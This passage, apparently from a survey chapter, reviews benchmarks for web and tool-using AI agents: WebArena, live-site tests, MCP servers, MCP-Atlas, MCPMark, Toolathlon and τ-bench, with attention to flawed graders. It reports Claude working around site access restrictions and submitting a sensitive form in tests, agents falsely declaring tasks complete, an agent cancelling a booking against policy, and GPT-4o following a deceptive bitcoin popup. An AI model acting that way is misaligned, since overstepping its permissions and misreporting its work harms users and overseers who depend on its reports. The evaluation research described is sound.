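Chen and colleagues also had each model state how confident it was in its answers. With the better search engine, the calibration error, or the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 9% for GPT-5 and 55% for GPT-4.1. Since GPT-4.1 was right only 35% of the time, an error that large almost certainly means it was far too confident. Scoring could penalize this by deducting as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one and giving zero for a blank. An agent should then answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and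 GPT-4.1 would lose points on many questions it should have left blank.

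## Operating websites

An agent can find a fact with just search and fetch tools, but to change a flight on an airline's website, it has to fill in fields and press buttons as a customer would. This takes only a few kinds of action. The hard part is working out what is on the page and which element to act on.

### How a model sees a page and acts on it

Suppose the airline from the earlier example offers no API, and the agent has to move booking K7QX2M to December 18 through the website. The harness can show it the page in three forms:

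| Form | What the model gets | What it can miss on this page |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | The code from which the browser builds the page, usually shortened to fit the context | That a cookie banner covers the "Change flight" button |
| Accessibility tree | An outline of the page's text, fields and buttons, which browsers produce for screen readers | The layout, and the purpose of any button that the site's programmers didn't label |
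| Screenshot | The visible part of the page as an image | A note about the 40-euro fee further down, and the options in a closed menu |

The accessibility tree of this invented page might begin like this:

```
[12] textbox "Booking reference"
[14] text "11 Dec 2026"
[15] button
[17] button "Change flight"
```

The harness has numbered the elements so that the model can refer to them. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set of actions: click an element, fill in a field, select an option, scroll, go to an address and go back. Here the model writes `fill('12', 'K7QX2M')`, and the harness finds element 12 and enters the text.

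The date is harder. Button 15 opens a calendar, but it has only an icon and no label, so a model that reads only the tree has to guess what it does. A model that sees a screenshot can recognize the icon. The open calendar shows December and January side by side, so the tree contains two buttons named "18". The screenshot shows which one belongs to December, but a model that works only from the screenshot has to give its click as pixel coordinates, and a small error selects the 17th or the 25th.

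A method called *Set-of-Mark* combines the two by drawing the element numbers onto the screenshot. The model can then find the right "18" in the image and click it by giving its element number.

After the click, the page redraws and the "Change flight" button becomes element 63. If the model still writes `click('17')`, the action fails or hits something else. Kerboua and colleagues found such stale references among the failures of recent agents. The agent then has to press the button, deal with the fee and read the confirmation. If it stops when the form looks complete, the airline's database will still have the old date.

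### WebArena

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models operate websites, using working copies that testers can run on their own machines and that contain data from real sites. The copies include a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and GitLab (a site for software projects), along with a map and Wikipedia.

The WebArena benchmark has 812 tasks. In one, the agent has to plan a tour of Pittsburgh's art museums. It finds the museums on Wikipedia, looks up their locations on the map, and writes the route into a file in a GitLab project. A program then checks the file's contents. When WebArena came out in 2023, the best agent based on GPT-4 completed 14.4% of the tasks, and people completed 78.2%.

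WebArena uses self-hosted copies of websites because live sites change and many use CAPTCHAs, puzzles that keep out automated visitors. Self-hosted copies have problems too. *Web$hell* (2026) had to drop 23 tasks because the Wikipedia data could not be downloaded. WebArena also doesn't reset its sites between tasks, so one task's changes can affect the next.

Developers also run the benchmark in different ways. For *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on an agent of that name, the developers added prompts for each task category and had five copies of GPT-4.1 vote on some of the outcomes, so the resulting score isn't comparable with one from the original setup.

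### Repairing the graders

WebArena's graders turned out to reject many successful attempts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, reproduce a comparison of the official verdicts with those of human reviewers on a sample of attempts:

| Model | Success, official grader (%) | Success, human reviewers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 29.5 | 33.3 |
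| Llama 3.3 | 18.4 | 22.4 |

The official score was 24 points too low for Claude 3.7 but only 4 points too low for the two weakest models. Unlike the faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, these errors changed the ranking. The grader placed Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although people rated GPT-4o 9 points higher.

*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks and found instructions that left the goal unclear and graders that checked for the wrong thing. Many graders used *substring matching*, which looks for the reference answer anywhere in the agent's reply. This can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. If the reference is "12", for example, "112 orders" passes and "twelve orders" fails.

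The repaired version requires a structured reply. ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation gives the example of a request for monthly counts of successful orders from January to May 2023. The agent has to state the type of task (retrieving data, changing something or navigating to a page), whether it succeeded, and the data. The grader converts each value to a standard form for its type, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. For impossible tasks, the agent has to give a specific reason, such as a missing record or a lack of permission, whereas the original accepted a general "N/A".

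Stating the type of task catches some false passes. The original grader checked only whether an agent had reached the page with the requested data, so it could pass an agent that never reported the data.

The new graders also read a recording of the traffic between the browser and the site. They can therefore regrade an old attempt without running the websites again, and a page redesign doesn't break them. However, they can miss a success that didn't involve the expected request. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that can publish a forum post through the site's API, in which case the browser never sends the request that the grader checks for.

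On the one agent that El hattami and colleagues tested, the repairs reduced false negatives, meaning successes that the grader rejects, by about 11%.

In a later audit, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on a subset of 165 tasks in four setups and reviewed every attempt that the original grader had failed. In each setup, they found that 9 to 14 of these attempts had succeeded, and counting them raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The best setup went from 30.9% to 38.2%. Since they didn't review the attempts that had passed, their corrections could only raise the scores.

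Even with the corrections, GPT-5.5 failed most of the tasks. The limit of 25 actions per task wasn't the main problem, because without added guidance the model completed 58 tasks when limited to 15 actions and 57 when limited to 25. Gan and colleagues saw it scroll up and down in loops, answer before it had looked at everything, and leave forms incomplete. They had also given it a written memory of its progress, which in some failed attempts recorded the task as nearly done when the agent had missed a click or hadn't saved the form.

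### WebArena-Pro

WebArena-Pro is a successor to WebArena from a different team, with 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications. The applications imitate services such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb, and the harness resets them before every task. Kerboua and colleagues wrote each task separately, whereas WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates. In 96 of the 300 tasks the agent has to work across two or more applications, and in 79 it has to use audio or video.

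Each task has a short list of criteria, and an attempt succeeds only if it meets all of them. One task, for example, requires the agent to read a chat history and create a file stating that a client meeting has moved to next Thursday. Where the expected result is unambiguous, a program checks for it in the application's database or in the agent's answer. For other criteria, a language model makes the final decision if the programs don't detect success. This allows correct but unexpected solutions to pass, but it also increases the chance that incorrect ones will.

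The judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, agreed with people on 89.5% of individual criteria, in a comparison where tasks had about 2.6 criteria each. If the judge decided all the criteria and its errors were independent, it would get every criterion of a task right only about 75% of the time. Programs check many of the criteria, so the actual verdicts should be more accurate.

An earlier version of *WebArena-Pro* gave 37.0% as the best score, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The November 2026 version has much higher ones:

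| Harness | Model | All tasks (%) | One application (%) | Several applications (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.3 | 67.2 | 52.1 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3 | 65.7 | 55.2 |
| OpenCode | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60.7 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 55.7 | 59.8 | 46.9 |
| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0 | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| GenericAgent | Gemma 4 31B | 30.3 | 38.2 | 13.5 |
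| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3 | – | – |

The improvement comes from harnesses as well as models. GenericAgent is a simple ReAct loop, while the other three are coding harnesses that also have browser tools, a shell and sub-agents. Moving Gemini 3.1 Pro from GenericAgent to OpenCode added 19 points. Within OpenCode, replacing Gemini with Kimi K3.1 Pro added another 13.

Agents were limited to 50 browser actions per task. In GenericAgent, 52% of failed attempts used all 50, compared with 15% in the programming harnesses. Raising this limit would therefore do little to prevent most of the stronger agents' remaining failures.

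In 59% of their 633 failures, those agents had met some of the criteria. Kimi K3.1 Pro collected the details for a sales order from two applications and entered them in a third, but ran out of actions with the order still marked "Not Saved". GPT-6.1 Sol wrote six requested files on its own machine but didn't finish creating them in the file-storage application. Opus 5.5 concluded that a page it was supposed to publish didn't exist, although the other agents found it.

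Every score in the table was lower on tasks that involved several applications. Opus 5.5 had the smallest drop of the five programming setups, at 10.5 points. These tasks require more steps, and the agent must carry exact details from one site to another. In one attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the right message but sent it to the wrong address.

### Tests on live websites

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) lists features of real websites that simulated ones often lack, including elaborate date pickers, pages embedded in other pages (iframes), and canvas elements, which are drawings whose contents don't appear in the HTML. Live sites have all of these features, but the sites change over time. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on real websites, and found that 47% had become invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

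By early 2025, several developers had reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live sites. Xue and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy, so they built an agent that could only search Google and open one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks, which means much of WebVoyager can be done without operating a website.

The Online-Mind2Web benchmark has 300 tasks on 136 sites. A simple agent solved 22% of a sample. People judged the attempts of six full agents. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on 56.3%, while the other four scored between 28% and 31%. One of those four, Browser Use, had a published score of 89% on another benchmark, WebVoyager. Of Operator's errors, 57.7% involved filters and sorting, such as a price range that didn't match the request.

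### How far automatic judges agree with people

Live sites rarely let a tester inspect their databases, so someone has to judge from the agent's actions and screenshots whether it succeeded. Most developers use a language model for this. Xue and colleagues compared several such judges with human verdicts:

| Judge | What it reads | Agreement using GPT-4o (%) | Agreement using o4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
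| WebVoyager's judge | Screenshots and the agent's final reply | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| Autonomous Evaluation | The last screenshot and the actions | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| WebJudge | Selected screenshots and the actions | 83.6 | 85.7 |

WebVoyager's judge often passed failed attempts because it accepted false statements in the agent's final reply. Autonomous Evaluation missed anything that had scrolled out of view by the end of the attempt. Xue and colleagues developed WebJudge, which lists the task's requirements, rates each screenshot for relevance, keeps the highest-rated ones, and then judges whether the attempt succeeded.

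Agreement of about 85% is still low for comparing agents. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 81.8% of Operator's attempts and scored it at 71.8%, which is 10.5 points too high. These two figures imply that it wrongly passed about 43 of the 300 attempts and wrongly failed about 12. With o4-mini, it scored Operator too low by 3 points and Claude 3.7 by 9. A difference of a few points between two agents on a live benchmark may therefore come entirely from the judge's errors.

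### Stricter rules

Akkil and colleagues found that hardly any two developers had followed the same procedure to obtain their WebVoyager scores. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as "impossible", though many were only difficult. They also rechecked by hand only the attempts that their judge hadn't passed, so their corrections, like those of Gan and colleagues, could only raise the score. Another developer changed a task to ask for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five. Some counted a CAPTCHA as a failure, and others didn't report what they did.

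More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates that have since passed. When testers replace them, the date they choose affects the difficulty, because an agent may have to click through the calendar month by month. Other tasks were ambiguous, such as one that told the agent to "book" a hotel when the writer only wanted it to find one.

The revised benchmark has 535 tasks. Each task names the website to use, and a script sets the dates relative to the day of the test. A person may solve CAPTCHAs for the agent, and the tester may repeat an attempt after an outage but not after an agent's mistake. Two people judge each attempt by written criteria and agreed in 95.9% of cases.

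Under these rules Operator scored 68.6%, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. Akkil and colleagues had also replaced some easy tasks with harder ones, so not all of the 18-point difference comes from stricter judging. Several of them work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent. Both studies tested agents that are now well behind the best, so the scores are useful mainly for showing how much results depend on the testing procedure.

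Live tests can also affect other people's websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real site or worked around access restrictions. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Developers who cut live access have to test on copies of websites, so it matters more how closely the copies resemble real sites.

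### Making copies fail like real sites

Copies of websites usually work, whereas real pages sometimes load slowly, return errors or appear with broken buttons. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds such failures to existing benchmarks by placing a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, between the agent's browser and the website. Without changing the agent or the website, the proxy can delay a page and replace it with a network error, return a server error, or hold back the scripts that make buttons work.

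A person would normally refresh a web page after an error. Kara and colleagues tested agents based on GPT-4o on three benchmarks, including REAL, a set of tasks on replicas of popular sites. They then repeated the test with an added instruction to refresh the page after an error.

| Benchmark | No fault (%) | Network error (%) | Network error, told to refresh (%) | Server error (%) | Server error, told to refresh (%) |
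|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

After a network error on WebArena, the agent averaged about 3 steps instead of 13, because it often declared the task infeasible right away. On WebVoyager, the instruction restored almost all of the lost performance, so the model could recover but didn't by default. On REAL, the instruction didn't help with network errors. GPT-4o is an old model, and the drops may be much smaller for current ones.

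Kara and colleagues also placed a popup over pages that offered free bitcoin and had a large "ACCEPT" button leading to a different site. GPT-4o clicked the button in 97% of the 112 REAL tasks. Sometimes the agent then continued its task on the wrong site. In one shopping task, it typed "laptop" into the search box of a prank website. This looks like pattern completion. Clicking the most prominent button closes many popups, and shopping often starts with a search box, but the text on the page showed that neither habit applied.

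Training can improve recovery from errors. In a later version of *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on trajectories in which an agent recovers from a failure, and the model's recovery rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms. This is good evidence that the training works, but the increase could be from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%, so we can't infer much from it about how reliable the trained model is.

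## Working across third-party services

If an airline offers an API, an agent can change the date of a booking without using the date picker on the airline's website. But the same trip may also require changing a hotel reservation, updating a shared calendar and messaging a colleague on Slack. Each service has its own request formats, login and error messages, and someone has to connect them all to the model.

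### From hand-written wrappers to MCP

Before there was a common standard, developers wrote a *wrapper* for each service. A wrapper is a function that turns the model's call into the web request the service expects, adds the access key and tidies up the reply. They also wrote each tool's schema. Connecting 10 applications to 30 services could take 300 wrappers.

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 to avoid this duplication. For each service, someone writes one *MCP server*, a program that offers the service's tools in a standard format, and any harness that supports MCP can use it. Ten applications and 30 services then need 40 pieces of software, one for each.

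When the harness connects, it asks the server for its tools (a request named `tools/list`) and gets back their names, descriptions and parameters. The harness puts these schemas into the prompt. If the model calls the booking tool from the earlier example, the harness sends the server this message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "change_booking",
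    "arguments": {"booking_id": "K7QX2M", "new_date": "2026-12-18"}
  }
}
```

The server contacts the airline's system and returns the result. The model receives the same information as it would from a hand-written wrapper, so MCP saves developers work but doesn't make a badly described tool easier to use.

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of such calls in which an agent has to update an online résumé in Notion, an application for notes and databases. The agent searches for "Online Resume" with `API-post-search` to get the page's id, which it needs to read the page with `API-get-block-children` and to add text with `API-patch-block-children`. The id is a long random string, so the model can't work it out from its knowledge of Notion.

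A model's score depends heavily on the quality of the server. Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same GitHub tasks through two different servers. It completed 16.3% with GitHub's official server and 31.5% with one from the company KlavisAI. On the Notion tasks, replacing the official server raised its score from 21.4% to 34.8%. The model often used fewer tokens with the better servers, too.

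### Long lists of tools

The GitHub server in MCPMark has 94 tools. If each tool's schema took 200 tokens, the list would take up 18,800 tokens of context before the agent did anything. An MCPMark task takes about 16 turns on average, and the harness resends the list each turn, so the model would process about 300,000 tokens of schemas per task, though providers charge less for repeated text.

Long lists also contain tools that are easy to confuse. Notion stores a page's text in units called blocks, so `API-get-block-children` returns the text, while `API-retrieve-a-page` returns the page's properties, such as its title. A model choosing by name would probably pick the wrong tool to read a page.

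One remedy is *tool search*. The prompt starts with a search tool and perhaps a few tools that most tasks need. The model describes an action, such as adding a comment to an issue, and the harness returns the best-matching schemas. Five of them would take 1,000 tokens instead of 18,800. Tool search fails if the model doesn't search for a suitable tool or if the search doesn't find it.

Another remedy is to let the model write a program that calls the tools. A task in Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, shows where this could help. The agent has to analyze music charts from the 1940s and create a spreadsheet with one sheet per year. Grok-Code-Fast-1 finished 1940, explained that the same steps would work for the other nine years, and declared the task complete after 66 turns. A short loop would cover all ten years (the function names are invented):

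```python
for year in range(1940, 1950):
    chart = google_sheets.read(sheet_ids[year])
    result = longest_runs_in_top_3(chart)
    excel.write_sheet("music_analysis_result.xlsx", str(year), result)
```

The charts pass through the program without entering the model's context. This saves tokens, but the model could miss a problem in the data. If the 1943 chart had its columns in a different order, the program could put values in the wrong columns of the spreadsheet without raising an error. A careful agent would print a few rows from each year and check them.

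Keeping large tool outputs out of the context is probably worthwhile. Li and colleagues found overlong outputs in roughly 15% to 35% of trajectories, depending on the model, and most models succeeded less often in those trajectories. The tasks were often simple, such as comparing prices. The harness had already cut these outputs to 100,000 characters and given the agent tools to page through the rest.

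A model can also write code to make up for a missing tool, but models don't always do so. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to update dataset pages on Hugging Face, but the MCP server had no tool for this. The prompt pointed to a file containing an access token, so the agent could have updated the pages with a few lines of Python. DeepSeek-V3.1 worked out what to write but didn't update the pages.

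### Why benchmarks turned to simulated services

A benchmark that relies on other companies' servers can break even if the benchmark itself hasn't changed. ToolBench, the test set from Qin and colleagues' *ToolLLM*, used live APIs from a marketplace. When Guo, Cheng and colleagues tried those APIs again for *StableToolBench* (2024), only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was unavailable, and some because the account lacked permission.

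The grader made matters worse, because it counted a task as passed if it judged the task unsolvable. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the same 200 tasks with two methods, working straight through and a search that backs out of dead ends. They ran each method three times, and these are the averages:

| Method | Tasks judged unsolvable | Answers judged correct | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
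| Straight through | 30.7 | 18.3 | 34.0 |
| Backing out of dead ends | 60.3 | 19.7 | 50.7 |

The second method produced only about one more correct answer per run. Most of its large apparent advantage came from the grader changing its verdict on whether the tasks were solvable. Qin and colleagues used the same rule to calculate their pass rates, so those rates are weaker evidence that skill learned by imitation carries over to new tools.

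StableToolBench keeps 765 of the 1,100 original tasks, those that a majority of three models labelled solvable, and replaces the live APIs with a virtual server. The server returns a stored reply if it has one for exactly the same call. Otherwise it tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 generates a reply based on the documentation and up to five real examples. The server then stores the new reply. When Guo and colleagues switched off half of the working tools, the scores changed by no more than the normal variation between gradings.

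Three people who compared the simulated replies with real ones had trouble telling them apart, and a reviewer found 90% of a sample of 50 consistent with the documentation. But Guo and colleagues ask only that a reply be reasonable, so a simulated weather service can return any plausible temperature. A grader then has to judge whether the agent's answer looks like a solution, because it can't check the answer against the actual weather. GPT-4 agreed with people on only 74% of those judgments.

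Simulation has remained popular because it is cheap and stable. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trained models to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs, and *ParaTool* (2026) still tests on StableToolBench. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) argues that MCP lets benchmarks return to real tools, because it gives those tools a stable common interface and also covers things like local files.

Real servers return authentic data, error messages and delays, but they also impose rate limits and change in ways testers don't control. Testers also have to undo any changes a test makes to the data. For a realistic Gmail inbox, a tester would need accounts for hundreds of senders and would have to restore the inbox before every attempt. Li and colleagues therefore run their own mail server, and likewise use open-source programs for the course website and the online shop, but they keep live connections to services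 such as Google Sheets and Notion.

### MCP-Atlas and grading by claims

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, mostly avoids the problem by asking agents only to look things up. Its 1,000 tasks use 36 real servers with 220 tools. A typical task takes three to six calls, usually to more than one server. In about a third of the tasks, the result of one call determines which call should come next.

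The prompts in MCP-Atlas don't name any tools. For each task, the agent gets 10 to 25 tools and needs three to seven of them. Most of the other tools come from the same servers as the ones it needs, so recognizing the right service isn't enough. However, a list of 25 is short compared with the 94 tools on the GitHub server, so MCP-Atlas doesn't test whether an agent can find a tool among hundreds.

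In one task, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls. The user also asks for the start date and locality of the company's advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate. The grader checks the agent's final answer against five claims:

1. The paper exists and has a certain title.
2. The abstract has a certain text.
3. Three campaigns tie for the highest rate, at 15%.
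4. They started on 2022-06-24, 2019-09-20 and 2017-09-09.
5. Their localities are National, International and International.

A language model gives each claim a score $s_j$ of 1 if the answer fully states it, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 otherwise. The *coverage* of an answer with $m$ claims is the average,

$$C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j,$$

and the agent passes if $C \ge 0.75$.

Suppose an agent gets the paper right but reports only the campaign from 2017. It misses the tie and gives one of three dates and one of three localities, so a likely set of scores is 1, 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Its coverage is 0.6, and it fails. If it adds that two other campaigns have the same rate, the third score becomes 1 and its coverage rises to 0.8. It then passes, even though it gives no details of those two campaigns.

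The threshold also allows some plain errors. An answer can get one listed claim completely wrong and still pass if there are at least four claims, but not if there are only three. The grader checks only for the listed claims, so an answer can contain other false statements without losing points.

GLM-4.5 scored 0.4 on this task. It found the paper, then looked for the campaigns in a tool for stored memories, which contained information about a construction company. It told the user that the data wasn't there. The campaigns were in Notion, which GLM-4.5 had the tools to search.

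When Bandi and colleagues varied the threshold, the order of the models barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 71.4% at a threshold of 0.65 to 53.8% at 0.85. MCP-Atlas scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model gets everything right.

The grading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 78% of the time. If it wrongly rejected 22% of correct claims, independently of one another, a perfect answer with five claims would pass only about 30% of the time. The best models now pass well over 70% of tasks, so the grader must wrongly reject fewer correct claims than that, or more of its mistakes must be accepting incorrect ones.

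### Failures and scores on MCP-Atlas

Bandi and colleagues also had Gemini assign each failed attempt to its main cause. These are the averages over 13 models, most of them from 2025:

| Category | Share of failures (%) | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 56.7 | The agent calls no tools at all (36.0) |
| Task understanding | 30.3 | The agent stops after part of the task (25.8) |
| Response quality | 8.5 | The calls are right but the conclusion is wrong |
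| Logical errors | 4.5 | The agent reasons badly about a result (3.5) |

Wrong parameters, which BFCL's single-call tests catch, caused only 14.2% of the failures. Far more often, the agent never started or gave up early. After a call returned an error, the next call succeeded about 60% of the time. Tool search could make the most common failure worse, because an agent that ignores tools listed in its prompt may be even less likely to search for unlisted ones.

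The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62.3% of the tasks. In April 2026 Scale AI upgraded the grader, had the harness retry calls after temporary errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. When it scored the models again under the new rules, Opus 4.5 rose to 69.8% and Gemini 3 Pro gained 16 points, going from 54.1% to 70.3%, while o3-pro gained less than a point.

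The leaderboard as of October 2026 uses the new rules:

| Model | Pass rate (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | ±1.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | ±2.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8 | ±2.10 |
| Qwen3.8 | 84.5 | ±2.25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.2 | ±2.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8 | ±2.40 |

The margins of the first five models overlap, so the list doesn't establish which of them is best. Half of the tasks are public, and most models with separate figures did somewhat better on those. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 75.4% on the public tasks and 70.6% overall, which implies about 66% on the private ones. The public tasks may be easier, or some models may have been trained on them.

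### MCPMark and Toolathlon

An agent that is good at looking up records may not be good at deleting them, which is riskier. MCPMark tests both, with 127 tasks that require agents to create, read, change and delete records in five environments: Notion, GitHub, a file system, a PostgreSQL database and a web browser. Each attempt starts from a prepared state. When the agent stops, a program, on average 210 lines long, checks the final state, and the harness then restores the prepared one.

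In 2025 GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, 52.56%, averaged over four runs. It solved 43 tasks in all four runs (33.86%, its pass^4), another 44 in only some of the runs, and 40 in none, so it solved 68.50% of the tasks at least once. In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro, with little thinking, reached 50.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 36.8%, more than twice the score of V3.1.

GPT-5 completed 76% of the tasks in PostgreSQL, which ran locally, but only 48% of those on GitHub and 42% of those in Notion, which are remote services. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because developers can easily simulate local software and generate training data for it, while realistic data from remote services is expensive. As evidence, they note that more reasoning helped mainly with the remote services. GPT-5's GitHub score rose from 27% at the lowest reasoning effort to 50% at the highest, while its PostgreSQL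 score hardly changed.

Training data is probably not the whole explanation, because KlavisAI's server nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 4's GitHub score without any change to the model. The tools also differ. The PostgreSQL server has nine, including `execute_sql`, which resembles a bash tool in that it accepts any query in a language models know well, whereas a GitHub agent has to choose from 94 separate functions.

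Most failed attempts in MCPMark ended normally, but with the wrong result. For GPT-5 at high effort, 84% of failures involved no crash, malformed call or exhausted limit. In one run of the résumé task, the agent said "All set" and described its changes. The checking program found only one new skill, though the user had asked for at least three, and none of the text that should have followed the new project.

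*The Tool Decathlon* presents Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools. It loads every tool from each server that a task needs, so the agent has 70 tools on average and up to 128. Li and colleagues deliberately keep the instructions short. In one task, the agent must record the results of a security audit in a sheet named "Week3" and has to open the sheets for the first two weeks to learn the format.

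The starting data is also realistic in size, which leads to errors of omission. Claude Sonnet 4 had to collect tasks from the work of more than ten developers and enter them in Notion. It entered only 91 of the expected 116 rows because it hadn't gone through all the files. In another attempt, it picked the right version of a model to publish and uploaded it, but left out the images that the accompanying page displays.

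Li and colleagues found that leading models rarely called tools that didn't exist. Every model made calls that returned errors, but models that made more of them didn't score clearly lower. An agent can learn how a tool works from an error message. For most models, though, attempts with errors succeeded less often than attempts without them.

*The Tool Decathlon* reported a best score of 38.6%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, in October 2025. By March 2026, its leaderboard had GPT-5.4 at 54.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 48.8%. Gemini solved 34.3% of the tasks every time in three runs, compared with 20.4% for Sonnet 4.5. Agentpedia, a site about AI models, lists scores from Anthropic's own tests of 61.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 59.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a version called Toolathlon Verified, so its result may not be comparable with these.

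### Grading the answer or the final state

MCP-Atlas grades what the agent tells the user, while MCPMark and Toolathlon grade what it did. Applied to the airline example, the two methods would miss different errors:

| What the agent does | Claims in the answer | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| Says the flight is on the 18th, but never paid the fee | Pass | Fail |
| Moves the flight to the 18th, but tells the customer it is on the 19th | Fail | Pass |
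| Moves the flight and reports it correctly, but also cancels the customer's hotel | Pass | Pass, unless the program checks the hotel |
| Calls no tool and guesses the new departure time correctly | Pass | No change to check |

Grading an agent by the claims in its answer makes sense when the user only asks for information, because the answer is all the user gets. It is less reliable when the user wants something done, because the only evidence that the agent did it is the agent's own report. The agent that wrote "All set" might well have passed a test based on its final message.

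A final-state check has a different weakness because its author must decide in advance what to inspect. The program that counted the rows in Notion could catch the 25 missing tasks because it had a complete list to compare them with. It would miss damage elsewhere in the workspace unless someone had included a check for it. Such a program can also fail an agent that solved the task in a valid but unexpected way, as happened in WebArena.

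Each check also takes a lot of skilled work. Building a Toolathlon task took a graduate student four to six hours, and each round of review took about five more. This helps explain why Toolathlon and MCPMark have just over 100 tasks each and MCP-Atlas has 1,000. Each of Toolathlon's 108 tasks is worth almost a full percentage point, so the 1.8-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 amounts to two tasks.

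A test could combine the two methods by using a program to check that the agent moved the flight and changed nothing else, and then checking that its message gives the right date and the fee. The agent would have to pass both checks, as an airline's customer would expect.

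## Serving a user through APIs, and doing it reliably

The tasks in MCP-Atlas and MCPMark state the whole request at the start, but an airline's customers rarely do. The agent has to ask which booking they mean and what alternatives they would accept, then check whether the airline's rules allow the change. BFCL's conversations can't test this because their user messages are fixed.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the customer-service company Sierra, has a second language model play the customer and gives the agent a written policy to follow. It introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task.

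### A simulated customer and a rulebook

In one τ-bench task, a simulated customer is instructed to ask to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles and, if the airline can't change the flight, to cancel and rebook. The agent isn't shown these instructions. It receives the customer's messages, the airline's policy and the schemas of 13 tools, such as `get_reservation_details` and `cancel_reservation`. Most of the tools read or change a database of invented customers and flights. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks and another 115 tasks set in an online shop, which has 15 tools.

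The grader checks both the final state and what the agent told the customer:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Either factor is 0 if its check fails, so an agent has to pass both. The conversation can otherwise take any course.

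This works only if each task has a single correct final database. If the instruction didn't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might name a different one each time, and a correct agent could fail. Yao and colleagues therefore ran the tasks repeatedly and rewrote the instructions until they found no more ambiguities.

OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench*, a page from a company that routes requests to many models, gives an example of the double check. GPT-4o mini had to downgrade five business-class reservations and tell the customer the total savings. It made all five changes correctly but reported $14,965 instead of $23,553, so it failed. The program checks the total by searching for the exact string "23553", so it would also reject "$23,552.50".

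An agent can pass without following the policy. The policy requires agents to get an explicit "yes" before they change the database, but the grader doesn't check for one.

### When the right outcome is no change

In another airline task, the customer wants to cancel reservation EHGLP3. The agent looks it up and finds a basic economy ticket, booked more than 24 hours ago, without travel insurance. The policy lets any customer cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class customers can always cancel, and economy customers can cancel only if they have insurance that covers their reason. EHGLP3 meets none of these conditions, so the agent has to refuse, and the goal state is an unchanged database.

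The `cancel_reservation` tool doesn't enforce the 24-hour rule, so if the agent calls it, the cancellation goes through. GPT-4o mini called it in one run and promised a refund of $208. In another run, the same model cited the rule and refused.

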